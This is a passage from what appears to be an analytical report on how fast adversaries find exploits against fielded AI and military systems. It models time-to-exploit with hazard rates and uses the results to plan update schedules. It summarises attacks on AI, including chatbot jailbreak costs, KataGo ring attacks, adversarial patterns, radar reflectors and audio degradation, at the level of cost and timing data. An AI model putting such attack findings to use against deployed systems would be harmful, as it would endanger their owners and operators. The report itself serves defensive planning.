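| Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, Ukrainian reserve officer and entrepreneur | late 2023 | 2 months | time until a current drone is obsolete |
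| Patt, citing Watling | March 2024 | 2 weeks | how long a new weapon works at its best before countermeasures emerge |
| Patt, citing Watling | March 2024 | 3 months | time until a radio needs reprogramming or replacement |
| Major Dmytro Tolstoluzhsky, Ukrainian defence ministry | early 2025 | 8–12 weeks | time between major changes in drones or electronic warfare |
| Defense.info | June 2025 | 3–6 months | how far Russian changes lag behind Ukrainian innovations |

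The people in the table are judging from experience, and none of them says how many cycles their figure is based on or where one cycle ends and the next begins. Crawford and Kalinin spoke at the same conference, which Breaking Defense reported in *‘They’re also learning’*, so their agreement may reflect a view that was common there. Tolstoluzhsky's range, given more than a year later, is better evidence for a cycle of about two months than their agreement is.

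Kalinin told the audience that anything he showed them would be obsolete within two months. He must have meant that it would no longer be the best available, not that it would be useless, since 30% of Russian drones in one area still used the older frequencies in 2025. An older drone can still destroy a truck whose jammer has broken down. Patt's two figures are consistent for a similar reason, since a radio may pass its peak after two weeks and remain useful for another two months or more.

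Defense.info's estimate of three to six months is the weakest of these. The article is unsigned and gives no basis for the figure. It also states that Russia needed a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation in early 2023 but as little as two or three days by 2024–25. Both could be true if the days refer to changing tactics or frequency and the months to copying and mass-producing a whole weapon, but the article does not make that distinction.

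## Estimating how fast adversaries learn

The officers who put the cycle in Ukraine at about two months didn't say how many attempts went into it. Thousands of people may have spent two months on a hard problem, or a few people may have taken that long to start on an easy one. To apply such a figure to another system, its owner has to separate how hard a system is to beat from how often people try.

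### A constant chance per attempt

The simplest model has one unknown. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance, p, of succeeding, whoever makes it and whatever has happened before. Then:

expected number of attempts = 1/p

expected time = 1/(p × attempts per hour)

Statisticians call p the hazard rate, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that none has succeeded yet. In the customs example, smugglers sent 300 parcels in 40 days before one of them found an exploit. If p was 1 in 300, the average wait at that pace would be 40 days, but the wait would be under four days about one time in ten and over 120 days about one time in twenty.

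Because waits vary so much, a single wait reveals little about p. In OpenAI Five's Arena, the first human win came in game 459, so the obvious estimate is 1 in 459. The 95% interval, the range of values that fit the result reasonably well, is far wider:

- If p were as high as 1 in 124, the humans would still have had a 2.5% chance of losing the first 458 games, since (1 − 1/124)^458 ≈ 0.025.
- If p were as low as 1 in 18,000, they would still have had a 2.5% chance of winning at least one of the first 459, since 1 − (1 − 1/18,000)^459 ≈ 0.025.

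The teams played about 75 games an hour, so the expected wait could have been anything from 1.7 hours to ten days.

The later wins narrow the range a lot. Over the whole event, humans won 42 of 7,257 games, or 1 in 173. If the games were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 250.

### Whether the Arena players improved

The first win took longer than expected at a constant rate of 1 in 173 games, which is weak evidence that the players got better. At that rate, the chance of no win in the first 458 games is (1 − 42/7,257)^458, or about 7%. The evidence is weaker still because the slow start prompted the question of whether the players had learned.

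The score on 20 April allows a better test. By then humans had won 9 of 1,932 games, or 1 in 215. They won 33 of the remaining 5,325, or 1 in 161. If their chance of winning had stayed constant, they would have won 11 of the earlier games on average, and nine or fewer more than a quarter of the time. The whole improvement came from the team that won ten games in a row. Without those ten wins, humans won about 1 in 231 of the later games, slightly less often than before.

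The crowd as a whole shows no sign of learning, but one team clearly learned a great deal, and an owner who watched only the overall win rate would have missed it. The mix of teams may also have changed, for instance if the strongest ones played on the first day.

Games by the same players, such as that team, are not independent, because the players bring the same skill to every game and remember what worked in the last one.

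Treating each team, rather than each game, as one unit gives a more realistic margin of error. The variance of the total is then roughly the sum of the squares of the teams' wins. That sum is about 140, of which the team with ten wins contributes 100. The margin on the 42 wins grows from about ±13 to ±23, and the interval for p widens to between 1 in 110 and 1 in 390. Even this interval is too narrow, because teams shared notes with each other.

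The count of attempts also excludes practice. GamesBeat reported 42,729 matches in total, so people played more than 35,000 cooperative games, where the bots were their teammates and they could study how the program behaved. One person played for nearly 30 hours.

These figures are for wins, and a win is not necessarily an exploit. The first clearly repeatable method appeared between game 1,900 and game 7,257. The same calculation as before gives a 95% interval for p of about 1 in 500 to 1 in 290,000. The rate at which people find exploits is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 500, even though this is one of the best-documented contests between humans and an AI.

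### Unequal skill and shared discoveries

Real adversaries differ in skill, which makes the hazard rate appear to fall. Imagine 100 groups attacking a system. Ten have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other 90 have a 0.1% chance. On the first attempt, the average chance of success is 1.1%. After 20 attempts each, most of the skilled groups have succeeded, and the average among groups still trying has dropped to 0.2%. This drop occurs because the remaining groups are mostly the weak ones, not because the system has become safer.

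Shared discoveries have the opposite effect. Suppose an exploit combines two clues, and each attempt has a separate 1% chance of revealing each one. If nobody keeps notes, both clues have to turn up in the same attempt, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. If everybody shares what they find, the group needs about 150. Adversaries who get a clear response to each attempt also learn which clues to keep. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) found that attacks on image classifiers worked better when the attacking program adapted to the system's answers, even when it saw only the final label.

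Outside AI, *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether chance or learning better explains success after repeated failure. The study followed 139,091 scientists applying for American medical research grants, 253,579 people involved in start-up companies, and 3,178 terrorist organisations. It counted a terrorist attack as successful if it killed at least one person.

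Pure chance predicts that attempts don't improve before the first success. In fact, the last failure before a success was better on average than the first failure, so people were learning. But learning should make long runs of failure rare, and there were more of them than chance alone would produce. Yin and colleagues fitted the lengths of these runs with a Weibull curve:

chance of at least n failures ≈ e^(−(n/λ)^β)

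Here λ sets the typical length and β sets the shape. If β is 1, every attempt has the same chance of success, as in the simple model. If β is below 1, the chance falls as failures accumulate. With β = 0.5, for example, the chance is a tenth as high at the 100th attempt as at the first.

They explain this with a model in which people build each attempt from parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application, and either reuse the best earlier version of a part or make a new one. In the model, people who draw on enough earlier attempts keep improving, while those who draw on slightly fewer keep discarding good parts and get stuck. The people who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times as those who never succeeded, but their attempts came faster and faster, and the difference was visible by the second failure.

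If adversaries of AI systems behave similarly, an owner learns little from how many times someone has failed and more from whether the attempts are speeding up. This assumption is very uncertain because, unlike grant reviewers, defenders try to make each attempt harder than the last.

### Systems that nobody has beaten yet

An average taken only over beaten systems is too low, because it omits the hardest ones. Statisticians treat an unbeaten system as an incomplete observation, in which the time to first exploit is known only to exceed the time so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the correction is easy:

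hazard rate = exploits found ÷ total effort spent on all systems, beaten or not

In FAR.AI's test of four chatbots, the average cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on whether the failures are counted. FAR.AI spent $58 to find a universal jailbreak for one model and less than $300 for another, and estimated that the other two would each cost more than $14,000. The two successes cost about $180 on average, but dividing all the spending by two gives about $14,200 per jailbreak.

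Neither figure describes any of the four models well, because the constant-chance model assumes that all four are equally hard to beat. The share of models still unbeaten at each level of effort is more informative. Half were beaten for less than $300, and the other half were still unbeaten at $14,000.

Yin and colleagues faced the same problem with people who had failed but might try again. They counted someone as unsuccessful only after at least five years without another attempt. Few AI systems stay in service that long, so most records of their survival will be incomplete.

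### Progress curves

A hazard rate describes the wait for a first success. For later successes, manufacturers have long used a progress curve, which describes how much faster people complete a task as they repeat it:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(n) is the length of the nth interval, T(1) is the length of the first, and b describes how quickly the intervals shrink. Suppose the first interval lasts 100 days. If b is 0.5, the 4th lasts 50 days, the 25th lasts 20 and the 100th lasts 10. If b is 1, those intervals last 25 days, 4 days and 1 day. If b is 0, the intervals don't shrink, and 100 of them take 27 years, compared with five years when b is 0.5.

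The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues applied the formula to insurgents. In Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, Johnson compares the insurgents' record to learning curves in manufacturing, with a "fatal day" as the product. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) defines a fatal day as one on which hostile action killed at least one member of the coalition forces in a province of Afghanistan or Iraq. The researchers fitted a curve to the intervals between fatal days in each province and found values of b scattered around 0.5. *Science* published their work on these patterns, including data on terrorist groups worldwide, in July 2011.

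The proposed explanation for the 0.5 is an arms race in which the insurgents' lead over the military grows or shrinks by one step at a time, with equal odds. After n steps, the lead has typically moved a distance of √n from where it started. If a larger lead means proportionally more frequent attacks, the intervals between attacks shrink as n^(−b), with b = 0.5. The value of b would be 1 if the military never adapted, because the lead would grow with every step, and 0 if the military matched every advance at once.

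Johnson and colleagues also found that a long first interval went with a steep curve:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀ T(1) − 1.25

They used this to predict later fatal days in a province from its first interval alone. Their predictions for Kandahar followed the real dates quite closely for about three years, and their worst prediction for any province still had the right order of magnitude.

This relation means that the curves for all provinces pass through roughly the same point, an interval of 24 days at about the 13th fatal day. Chance could produce at least part of this pattern. If intervals everywhere varied only at random around a few weeks, a province that happened to have a long first interval would also appear to speed up afterwards.

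The data also have problems. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objects that the published study used about 440 fatal bombings in Afghanistan, or about 2% of the 21,000 or more insurgent bombs that exploded or were found. It adds that the study never properly tested rival explanations.

Growth could also explain why attacks become more frequent. If an insurgency doubles in size, the intervals between its attacks will halve even if nobody learns anything. Progress can reverse, too. Johnson and colleagues had to cut off the Iraqi data where intervals began to lengthen, around the time the United States sent more troops. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) fits the same formula to drone strikes and reports that the escalation slowed after a main drone base closed in 2011.

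There is hardly any AI data to fit a progress curve to. The ring attacks on successive repaired versions of KataGo took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days. A steep curve drawn through those three numbers would be misleading, because the attackers had different head starts and reached different win rates. Progress curves are a reasonable way to describe one group's record against one opponent, but a poor way to predict how fast a new group will beat a new system.

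### The quiet period in software

Ordinary software provides far more cases. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured how long it took for somebody to publish the first exploitable flaw in each of 700 releases of 38 popular programs. The median was 110 days, and the times ranged from one day to more than three years.

They then compared this wait with the time between the first flaw and the second. If the hazard rate were constant, the first wait would be longer in half of all cases. It was longer in 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance if the 700 cases were independent. They aren't fully independent, because a single flaw can be the first one found in several versions, but the effect appeared in most kinds of software.

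The result is surprising if attackers find the easiest flaws first, since the second flaw should then take longer to find. Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers need time to become familiar with a program. After the first discovery, they have tools and ideas that help with the second, and other attackers may take the discovery as a sign that the program is weak. Part of the effect might also arise because a new release gains users and attackers gradually, so attempts per day could rise even if the chance of finding a flaw per attempt stayed the same.

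Reused code shortened the quiet period. In 77% of cases, the first flaw in a new version also affected earlier versions, so attackers had more time to study that code. In about a fifth, the flaw was already public when the new version came out. Access to the source code seems to have helped attackers surprisingly little. The median quiet period was 115 days for programs with public source code and 98 days for the others.

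An AI update that adjusts an existing network is more like a minor release built on old code than a new program. Its owner shouldn't count on 110 quiet days, especially if adversaries have saved attacks that worked on the last version.

### From disclosure to attack

Once a flaw is public, attackers move much faster, though the figures depend on when the clock starts:

- **From the release of a fix.** Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest average at −7 days, which means that attacks typically began a week before a fix existed.
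- **From publication of the flaw.** Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the security company VulnCheck found a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. But Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, relays a much faster record from another company, Rapid7. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, gives Rapid7's average for serious flaws as three days or less.
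- **From publication of working attack code.** Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports CrowdStrike's finding that attackers exploited 91% of such flaws within 48 hours. The fastest attack came after 35 minutes.

A median of 80 days and an average of three can both be right, because they presumably cover flaws of different ages. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers all 495 flaws, old and new, whose exploitation came to light in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them by the day of publication, while 11% had been public for more than four years. Rapid7 presumably looked mostly at recent flaws. A flaw published in September can enter an October report only if somebody exploited it quickly, so a sample of recent flaws makes exploitation look fast.

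The fall from 120 days to 80 may also overstate how much attackers have sped up. If researchers publish more flaws each year, the list of exploited flaws will contain more recently published ones, even if attackers take as long as before to exploit each one. These medians and averages all exclude flaws that nobody exploited.

Researchers do not yet agree on how much AI contributes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Townsend reports that Rapid7 found AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked. VulnCheck's researcher told Infosecurity Magazine that the evidence so far favours defenders, who can use the same models to find flaws first.

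For AI systems, these records are a better guide to spread time than to the time to first exploit, because the attackers only have to use a weakness that somebody else has already found and described. The quiet period is closer to the time to first exploit.

### The estimates side by side

The confidence ratings in the table below are judgements rather than calculations. High means the next case of the same kind would probably fall within a factor of three of the estimate, medium means within a factor of about ten, and low means it could easily fall outside that range.

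| Case | Estimate | Unit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, first human win | 459 | games | low: a single event |
| OpenAI Five, first repeatable method | 1,900 to 7,257 | games | low: a single event |
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot, three kinds of exploit | roughly 1,000 at most | games | low: nobody recorded when |
| KataGo, ordinary public use | none known in three years | calendar time | low: few users tried |
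| KataGo, ring attack by machine | 2,223 | GPU-days | medium |
| KataGo, new attack after a repair | 293 to 1,697 | GPU-days | medium |
| Chatbots, safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes to over 7 hours | expert time | medium |
| Chatbots, automated search | $58 to over $14,000 | dollars | medium |
| Chatbot with new filters, public contest | 5 days | calendar time, 339 people | low: a single contest |
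| AI agents, replayed attacks in 2025 | 10 to 100 | attempts | low: newer agents resist better |
| Camera system against Marines | all eight succeeded | attempts | low: an anecdote |
| Ordinary software, first published flaw | 110 (median) | days from release | medium: wide range |
| Ordinary software, publication to known attack | 80 (median) | days | low: depends on which flaws count |
| Second World War devices, first countermeasure | usually 1 to 3 | months | medium |
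| Second World War devices, countermeasure in wide use | 1.3 to 14, or never | months | medium |
| GPS-guided bombs in Ukraine, first effective jamming | a few | weeks | low: one weapon |
| Drones and jammers in Ukraine, major changes | 8 to 12 | weeks | medium |

None of the rows warrants high confidence. Most of the cases with a calendar time took between a few days and a few months, but that is partly because people write about systems that somebody has beaten. KataGo went three years without a reported exploit, which shows that the time can be much longer when hardly anyone is trying.

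### Whether game rates carry over to war

The Arena's 459 games took about six hours because the program could play hundreds of games at once. An army that meets an enemy system once a day would need 15 months for as many attempts. But encounters in war can be much more frequent. Ukraine has at times lost 10,000 drones in a month, or about 330 a day, which would give an enemy 459 encounters in a day and a half.

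A more general difference is that a tank crew may die trying a silly idea, whereas an Arena team only lost an evening. Soldiers will therefore test fewer strange ideas, and such ideas were largely how visitors beat OpenAI's one-on-one bot.

Feedback is usually worse too. If soldiers recognise only one success in five, they need five times as many attempts to notice that something works. They can also credit the wrong cause, as British intelligence apparently did when it thought its jamming had defeated the X-Gerät beams. Secrecy adds to the delay. Arena players posted their findings publicly, but a unit that finds a weakness may tell only its own headquarters. German scientists understood the captured 10-centimetre radar months before U-boat command did.

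Even a quick discovery may not lead to a quick countermeasure. If engineers need three months to build and distribute a jammer, it hardly matters whether they discover the right frequency in a day or a week. The Arena has no such delay, since a team that had thought of creep cutting could try it in the next game.

Other differences help armies learn faster. They have much stronger motives than KataGo's users, and they can pay people to do nothing but look for weaknesses. They can also capture equipment. If a captured drone's software still runs, engineers can test attacks on it in private, with perfect feedback and no casualties, much as researchers trained their attacker against a downloaded copy of KataGo. The attempt rate could then rise from a few a day to a few thousand an hour.

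These effects pull in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes, so an owner shouldn't convert a game rate into a military one with a fixed multiplier. It is safer to estimate the number of attempts directly and try a wide range of values for p. Suppose an AI camera guards a depot and 20 people a month try to get past it. If p is 1 in 459, the expected wait for the first success is 23 months. If p is 1 in 50, it is about 11 weeks. If intruders do as well as the Marines did, the camera will probably fail in the first week.

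### RAND's study of attacks in the field

Zhang and colleagues at RAND examined how feasible attacks on military AI would be in practice. They imagined American forces using three AI systems to search for a valuable enemy vehicle. The systems analysed camera footage, radar images and intercepted speech. The enemy wanted to stay hidden and could change only the physical world, not the data inside American computers. The researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

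For cameras, the main obstacle was scale. The printed patterns that stopped working on a Jeep at about 100 feet would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances. Video also gives the AI many chances to spot the vehicle. Even if a pattern fooled the AI in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second it would still spot the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. That assumes errors in successive frames are independent, which they probably aren't, since neighbouring frames look almost the same. A pattern that works might therefore hide the vehicle for much longer.

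Corner reflectors are cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots on radar. Simulating one on each vehicle cut the AI's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57% to 32%. Simulating reflectors scattered at random had no effect.

In the speech tests, crude attacks reduced accuracy more than a sophisticated one. The AI normally identified the speaker in 82% of recordings. An attack that adds calculated, barely audible noise reduced accuracy to 70%, but it required full knowledge of a speech model and failed when the researchers played it through the air. Ordinary static reduced accuracy to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate by 10%, which listeners can't hear, reduced it to 32%.

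The crude methods were therefore cheaper and worked better, and neither required any knowledge of the AI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simpler techniques are often more practical than specially designed attacks, which limits how much their main conclusion should reassure an owner. The Marines who got past the DARPA camera and the protesters who stopped driverless taxis with traffic cones had no inside knowledge either. Adversaries don't care whether academics would call a method an attack on AI, so a low risk from printed patterns is weak evidence of how long the first exploit will take.

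They recommend combining several kinds of sensor, because a pattern that fools a camera won't fool a radar. But they also describe a case in which several sensors failed together. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified her at least six times, and each time discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

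Their most doubtful claim is that an adversary can use an attack only once if the owner discovers it, because retraining a model on a specific example is easy. In the radar test, retraining restored the score to 56%, but they tested the retrained model on the same kind of reflector in the same position, at the centre of each vehicle. KataGo also passed that kind of test against the original ring attacker, then lost to rings in a different part of the board.

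## How often a fielded system should be updated

Adversaries usually look for a new exploit after each repair, so an owner has to decide how often to update the system. One way to compare update schedules is by exposed share, the fraction of a system's service life during which an adversary has a working exploit.

### Two policies

Some owners repair a system only after an adversary has exploited it. If finding an exploit takes E weeks on average and repairing it takes R weeks, the system is safe for E weeks and exposed for R weeks in each cycle:

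exposed share = R/(E + R)

If E is eight weeks, about the pace that officers report from Ukraine, an owner who takes a week to repair each exploit is exposed 11% of the time. An owner who takes 95 days, as with the customs scanner, is exposed 63% of the time.

Other owners update every C weeks whether or not anything has gone wrong. Assume that every update cancels all the exploits that adversaries have, and that the hazard rate is constant. The chance that nobody has found a new exploit t weeks after an update is then e^(−t/E). Adding this up over the C weeks until the next update gives E(1 − e^(−C/E)) safe weeks on average. Dividing by C gives the safe share, and the rest is exposed:

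exposed share = 1 − (E/C)(1 − e^(−C/E))

If adversaries take an average of eight weeks to find an exploit after an update (E), a system updated every two weeks is exposed about 12% of the time. The share rises to 37% with updates every eight weeks and 75% with updates every 32 weeks. When the update interval (C) is much shorter than E, the share is close to C/(2E), so halving the interval roughly halves the exposure. Halving a long interval helps less, and going from 32 weeks to 16 only cuts the share from 75% to 57%.

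An owner who repairs the system within a week of each exploit does about as well as one who updates it every two weeks, but makes about six updates a year instead of 26.

### When an update does not reset the search

The scheduled policy looks good partly because each update is assumed to cancel every exploit. An owner who doesn't know about an exploit can cancel it only by luck, for instance if retraining changes the behaviour it relied on. In ordinary software, most of the first flaws found in new versions also affected older ones, so updating had not removed them.

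Adversaries may also search faster the second time. The first re-attack on KataGo took about half as much computing power as the original attack, though it also won only about half as often. The table shows how much each problem matters:

| Time between updates | Assumptions hold | Re-attacks take 4 weeks, not 8 | Each update has a 50% chance of cancelling an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 12% | 21% | 28% |
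| 8 weeks | 37% | 57% | 61% |
| 32 weeks | 75% | 88% | 88% |

If each search for an exploit took half as long as the one before, even updates every two weeks would soon be inadequate. The exposed share of each interval would rise from 12% in the first to 21% in the second and 75% by the fifth. The records contain no evidence that adversaries keep speeding up like this, but nobody has followed one system through enough repairs to rule it out.

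Assuming a constant hazard rate can also be too pessimistic. It implies that someone who has searched for seven weeks is no closer to success than a beginner, so an update has no progress to wipe out. If every search instead took exactly eight weeks and each update forced adversaries to start again, updating every seven weeks would keep the system safe indefinitely. But an owner shouldn't count on updates forcing adversaries to start again, because KataGo's attackers kept their old programs and built on them.

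Updates also take time to prepare. The customs service needed five weeks to retrain its model, test it and install it everywhere. Suppose it started a new batch of repairs every two weeks and learned of every exploit immediately. An exploit would still last about six weeks, with one week spent waiting for the next batch to start and five spent preparing and installing the repair. The exposed share would be 6/(8 + 6), or 43%, rather than 12%. The service should speed up preparation before it updates more often.

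### What an update costs

Frequent updates would be an easy choice if they were free. To include their cost, let K be the number of weeks of exposure that would do as much damage as one update costs. The owner then wants to minimise K/C plus the exposed share, and the best interval C satisfies:

K = E − (E + C)e^(−C/E)

If E is eight weeks, the best interval between updates depends on how much exposure would be as bad as making one update. The best interval is two weeks if that amount is a day and a half, eight weeks if it is about two weeks, and 32 weeks if it is about seven weeks. If it is eight weeks or more, scheduled updates are never worthwhile, because each one provides fewer than eight safe weeks on average.

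A faster adversary can therefore be a reason to stop scheduled updates. If an update costs as much as five weeks of exposure, it is worth making about every 17 weeks when E is eight weeks, but never when E is four weeks. In the second case, the owner would have to make updates cheaper or find another defence.

Much of the work of updating a system is retesting it, and the American F-35 fighter is an extreme example. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found in 2020 that a plan to deliver new F-35 software every six months was "not working". Changes often made the software unstable or harmed other functions. For one version, engineers planned four test builds and needed 12.

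The problem persisted in 2025. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* describes a software version that engineers still had not released more than 45 months after its first test flight. They had planned three builds and made at least 13. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it that year, many about functions that had worked before. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing, the rerunning of old tests to check that a change has not broken anything.

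Neural networks make regression testing harder because retraining adjusts parameters that the network also uses for other tasks. For example, a new version of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot played the opening badly and the rest of the game very well.

Updates can also make operators trust a system less. If an update changes the mistakes a camera makes, guards must relearn which of its alarms to ignore. Operators also find it hard to trust a system when they can't check that it works. In Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023), Colonel Joshua Koslov of the US Air Force complains that the service had no way to assess whether an F-35's electronic warfare equipment was ready for combat.

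Finally, an update gives the adversary information. Someone with copies of both versions can compare them and may discover the weakness that was repaired, which endangers everyone who has not yet installed the update. Even without a copy, adversaries whose exploit stops working can guess that the owner has noticed it. An owner may therefore prefer to prepare the repair for a minor exploit but not release it until it is needed.

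A customer who receives a repair has to decide how long to wait before installing it. Suppose that one repair in ten has a serious fault, and that early users find half of the remaining faults each week. Waiting one week lowers the chance of installing a faulty repair by 5 percentage points, a second week by 2.5 and a third by 1.25. Suppose also that each week without the repair brings a 2% chance of an attack that would do as much damage as a faulty repair. The best delay is two weeks, because a third week would add more risk than it removed.

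If the chance of an attack is 10% a week, the customer should install the repair at once. Attackers often use published attack code within two days, so waiting makes most sense while no such code is public. The maker of an AI system can find some of an update's faults sooner by releasing it to a small share of users first.

### Retaking a system that someone may have captured

Sometimes a system's owner cannot tell whether an adversary already controls it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for a resource, such as a server, that only one of them can control at a time. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, which has a cost, but neither knows who is in control until they move. Each player's score is the fraction of time they are in control minus the average cost of their moves per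 unit of time.

In the simplest version of the game, which *BG-FlipIn* (2025) also builds on, each player moves at a fixed interval, starting at a random time. Suppose the defender moves every two weeks and the attacker every eight. One in four of the defender's intervals then contains an attack, on average halfway through, so the attacker controls the server an eighth of the time.

Each attack in this example wins the attacker a week of control on average, so an attacker is better off not attacking if an attack costs more than that week is worth. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that a defender can drive attackers out by moving fast, if the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's.

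They also worked out whether the defender should move at regular intervals. If neither player learns about the other's moves, regular intervals beat random ones with the same average length, because random moves sometimes come close together, which wastes money, and sometimes leave long gaps. But an attacker who finds out when the defender last moved can strike just after each regular move and keep control for almost the whole interval.

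The defender can make the time of its last move useless to the attacker by choosing intervals so that a move is equally likely at every moment. In experiments, a fixed pause followed by a random wait worked even better.

A defender can sometimes do at least as well by moving at regular intervals as at random ones. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a defender who protects several machines on a limited budget while the attacker watches. In this setting, regular moves by the defender and randomly timed attacks that don't react to the defender are best responses to each other. van Dijk and colleagues left open how players should adapt to each other in general. *QFlip* (2019) addresses this question with a program that learns when to move by trial and error.

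The FlipIt model fits stolen passwords better than exploits. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply it to resetting passwords, replacing encryption keys and restarting virtual machines from a clean copy. Restarting a hijacked AI agent would also remove the intruder but leave the weakness that let them in.

A FlipIt attacker also succeeds immediately, whereas finding a new exploit takes an uncertain amount of time. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* adds this search time and recommends that the defender learn how long the attacker's searches usually take. For AI, FlipIt is useful mainly as a warning against predictable updates. Adversaries who know the date of the next update can save a second exploit for the day after.

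### How air forces update their threat libraries

Air forces have decades of practice at updating fielded systems as opponents adapt. A military aircraft carries a mission data file, a library of known radar signals that its equipment uses to identify and respond to threats. If the enemy changes a radar's signal, the aircraft may not recognise the radar until someone updates the file.

The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the official American manual, divides the work into four stages: detecting a change, working out its effects, reprogramming, and delivering the result. The staff may also decide to do nothing, or to advise crews to change tactics until a new file is ready. They start without waiting for intelligence analysts to confirm the change.

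The manual sets three priority levels for changes. In an emergency, staff work around the clock and set aside all other work. Urgent changes must reach the field within 72 hours, and routine ones normally wait for the next block of updates.

Actual update times have varied widely. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that reprogramming could take weeks to months during the Cold War, because the signal had to go back to a laboratory. In 2023 Koslov, who then led the wing responsible for reprogramming, said that F-15s and B-52s had received updates every three months. His goal, for only the most serious new threats, was an update within three hours of detection. A later commander told reporters that even three hours was too slow.

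Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours* reports Koslov's June 2024 claim that more than half of the wing's 70-odd systems were near or under the three-hour mark. The claim followed the wing's own exercise, and "near" is vague. Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes a more concrete result, in which specialists analysed data from an E-3G radar aircraft in flight, corrected its file and sent it back within an hour.

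Updates for new aircraft can take far longer. In its 2017 report, DOT&E estimated that the F-35's reprogramming laboratory would need 12 to 15 months to produce the first verified file for new software. Files for other parts of the world would follow about every three months. In a 2016 urgent reprogramming exercise, the laboratory's staff needed twice as many hours as the Air Force's standard for a mature system. They lacked equipment, and some of their analysis tools were unsuited to operational use.

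Unfamiliar equipment causes delays too. Air Combat Command reports that a team preparing F-16s for Ukraine took two weeks just to understand the aircraft's electronic warfare system, and considered that exceptionally fast. A company that builds its product on another company's AI model could have the same problem in an emergency.

The exposed-share formulas help explain why the Air Force wants such fast updates. If each new enemy signal counts as an exploit and one appears every eight weeks on average, updating an aircraft's library every three months leaves it out of date about half the time. Repairs within 72 hours cut this to 5%, and repairs within three hours cut it to 0.2%. When new signals appear at that rate, most of the gain comes from reaching 72 hours.

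An enemy in a major war might change signals every day. An air force that needed 72 hours for each repair would then be out of date 75% of the time, compared with 11% for one that needed three hours. The RAND study *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023) argues that reprogramming must eventually take seconds to minutes, which would require equipment that can work out a response on board. Koslov said in 2023 that this technology was "pretty far away".

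Reprogramming a system faster means checking the changes less thoroughly. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a matrix that squadrons use to weigh speed against a full technical review and to tell commanders how much risk they are accepting.

An updated file protects an aircraft only once it has been loaded. In one exercise, a unit lost several fighters to a simulated threat that was missing from the unit's files. Specialists sent a new file in time for the next mission, but the unit did not know it had arrived and lost aircraft again. The crews loaded the file the following day and survived. Poor communication had doubled the number of missions on which the fighters were vulnerable.

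Even units that know about an update may need hours to install it. An 8th Fighter Wing instruction sets a target of reprogramming the first aircraft within two hours of notification. Luke Air Force Base lets units fit routine updates around training and maintenance. AI cameras and drones could face the same delay.

### Keeping some modes for wartime

Air forces prepare for sudden changes partly because they expect enemies to have wartime reserve modes, which are ways of operating a radar or other device that are kept hidden in peacetime. Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1* gives these modes as a reason for rapid reprogramming. The United States has had its own policy on them for decades. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 10-703* cites an implementation plan from 1987 and a policy from 1990.

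Keeping a mode in reserve stops the enemy from searching for ways to exploit it before a war. If finding an exploit takes eight weeks of contact with a system, a mode first used on the first night of a war should last about eight weeks. A mode that the enemy has watched for years may already be useless. Three reserve modes, each introduced as soon as the enemy defeats the last, would last 24 weeks in total on average if they had no weaknesses in common.

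A reserve AI model would need thorough private testing, because no real adversary would have tried to break it, and operators would need to practice with it where the enemy could not watch. It should also differ enough from the fielded model to have different weaknesses. If both were trained in the same way on the same data, the same exploit might defeat the reserve on its first day of use.

### The American 30-day target for new AI models

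The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, has made speed its official policy for AI. A memo of 9 January orders its chief AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". It also calls for pushing out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

This would be a major change. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud.

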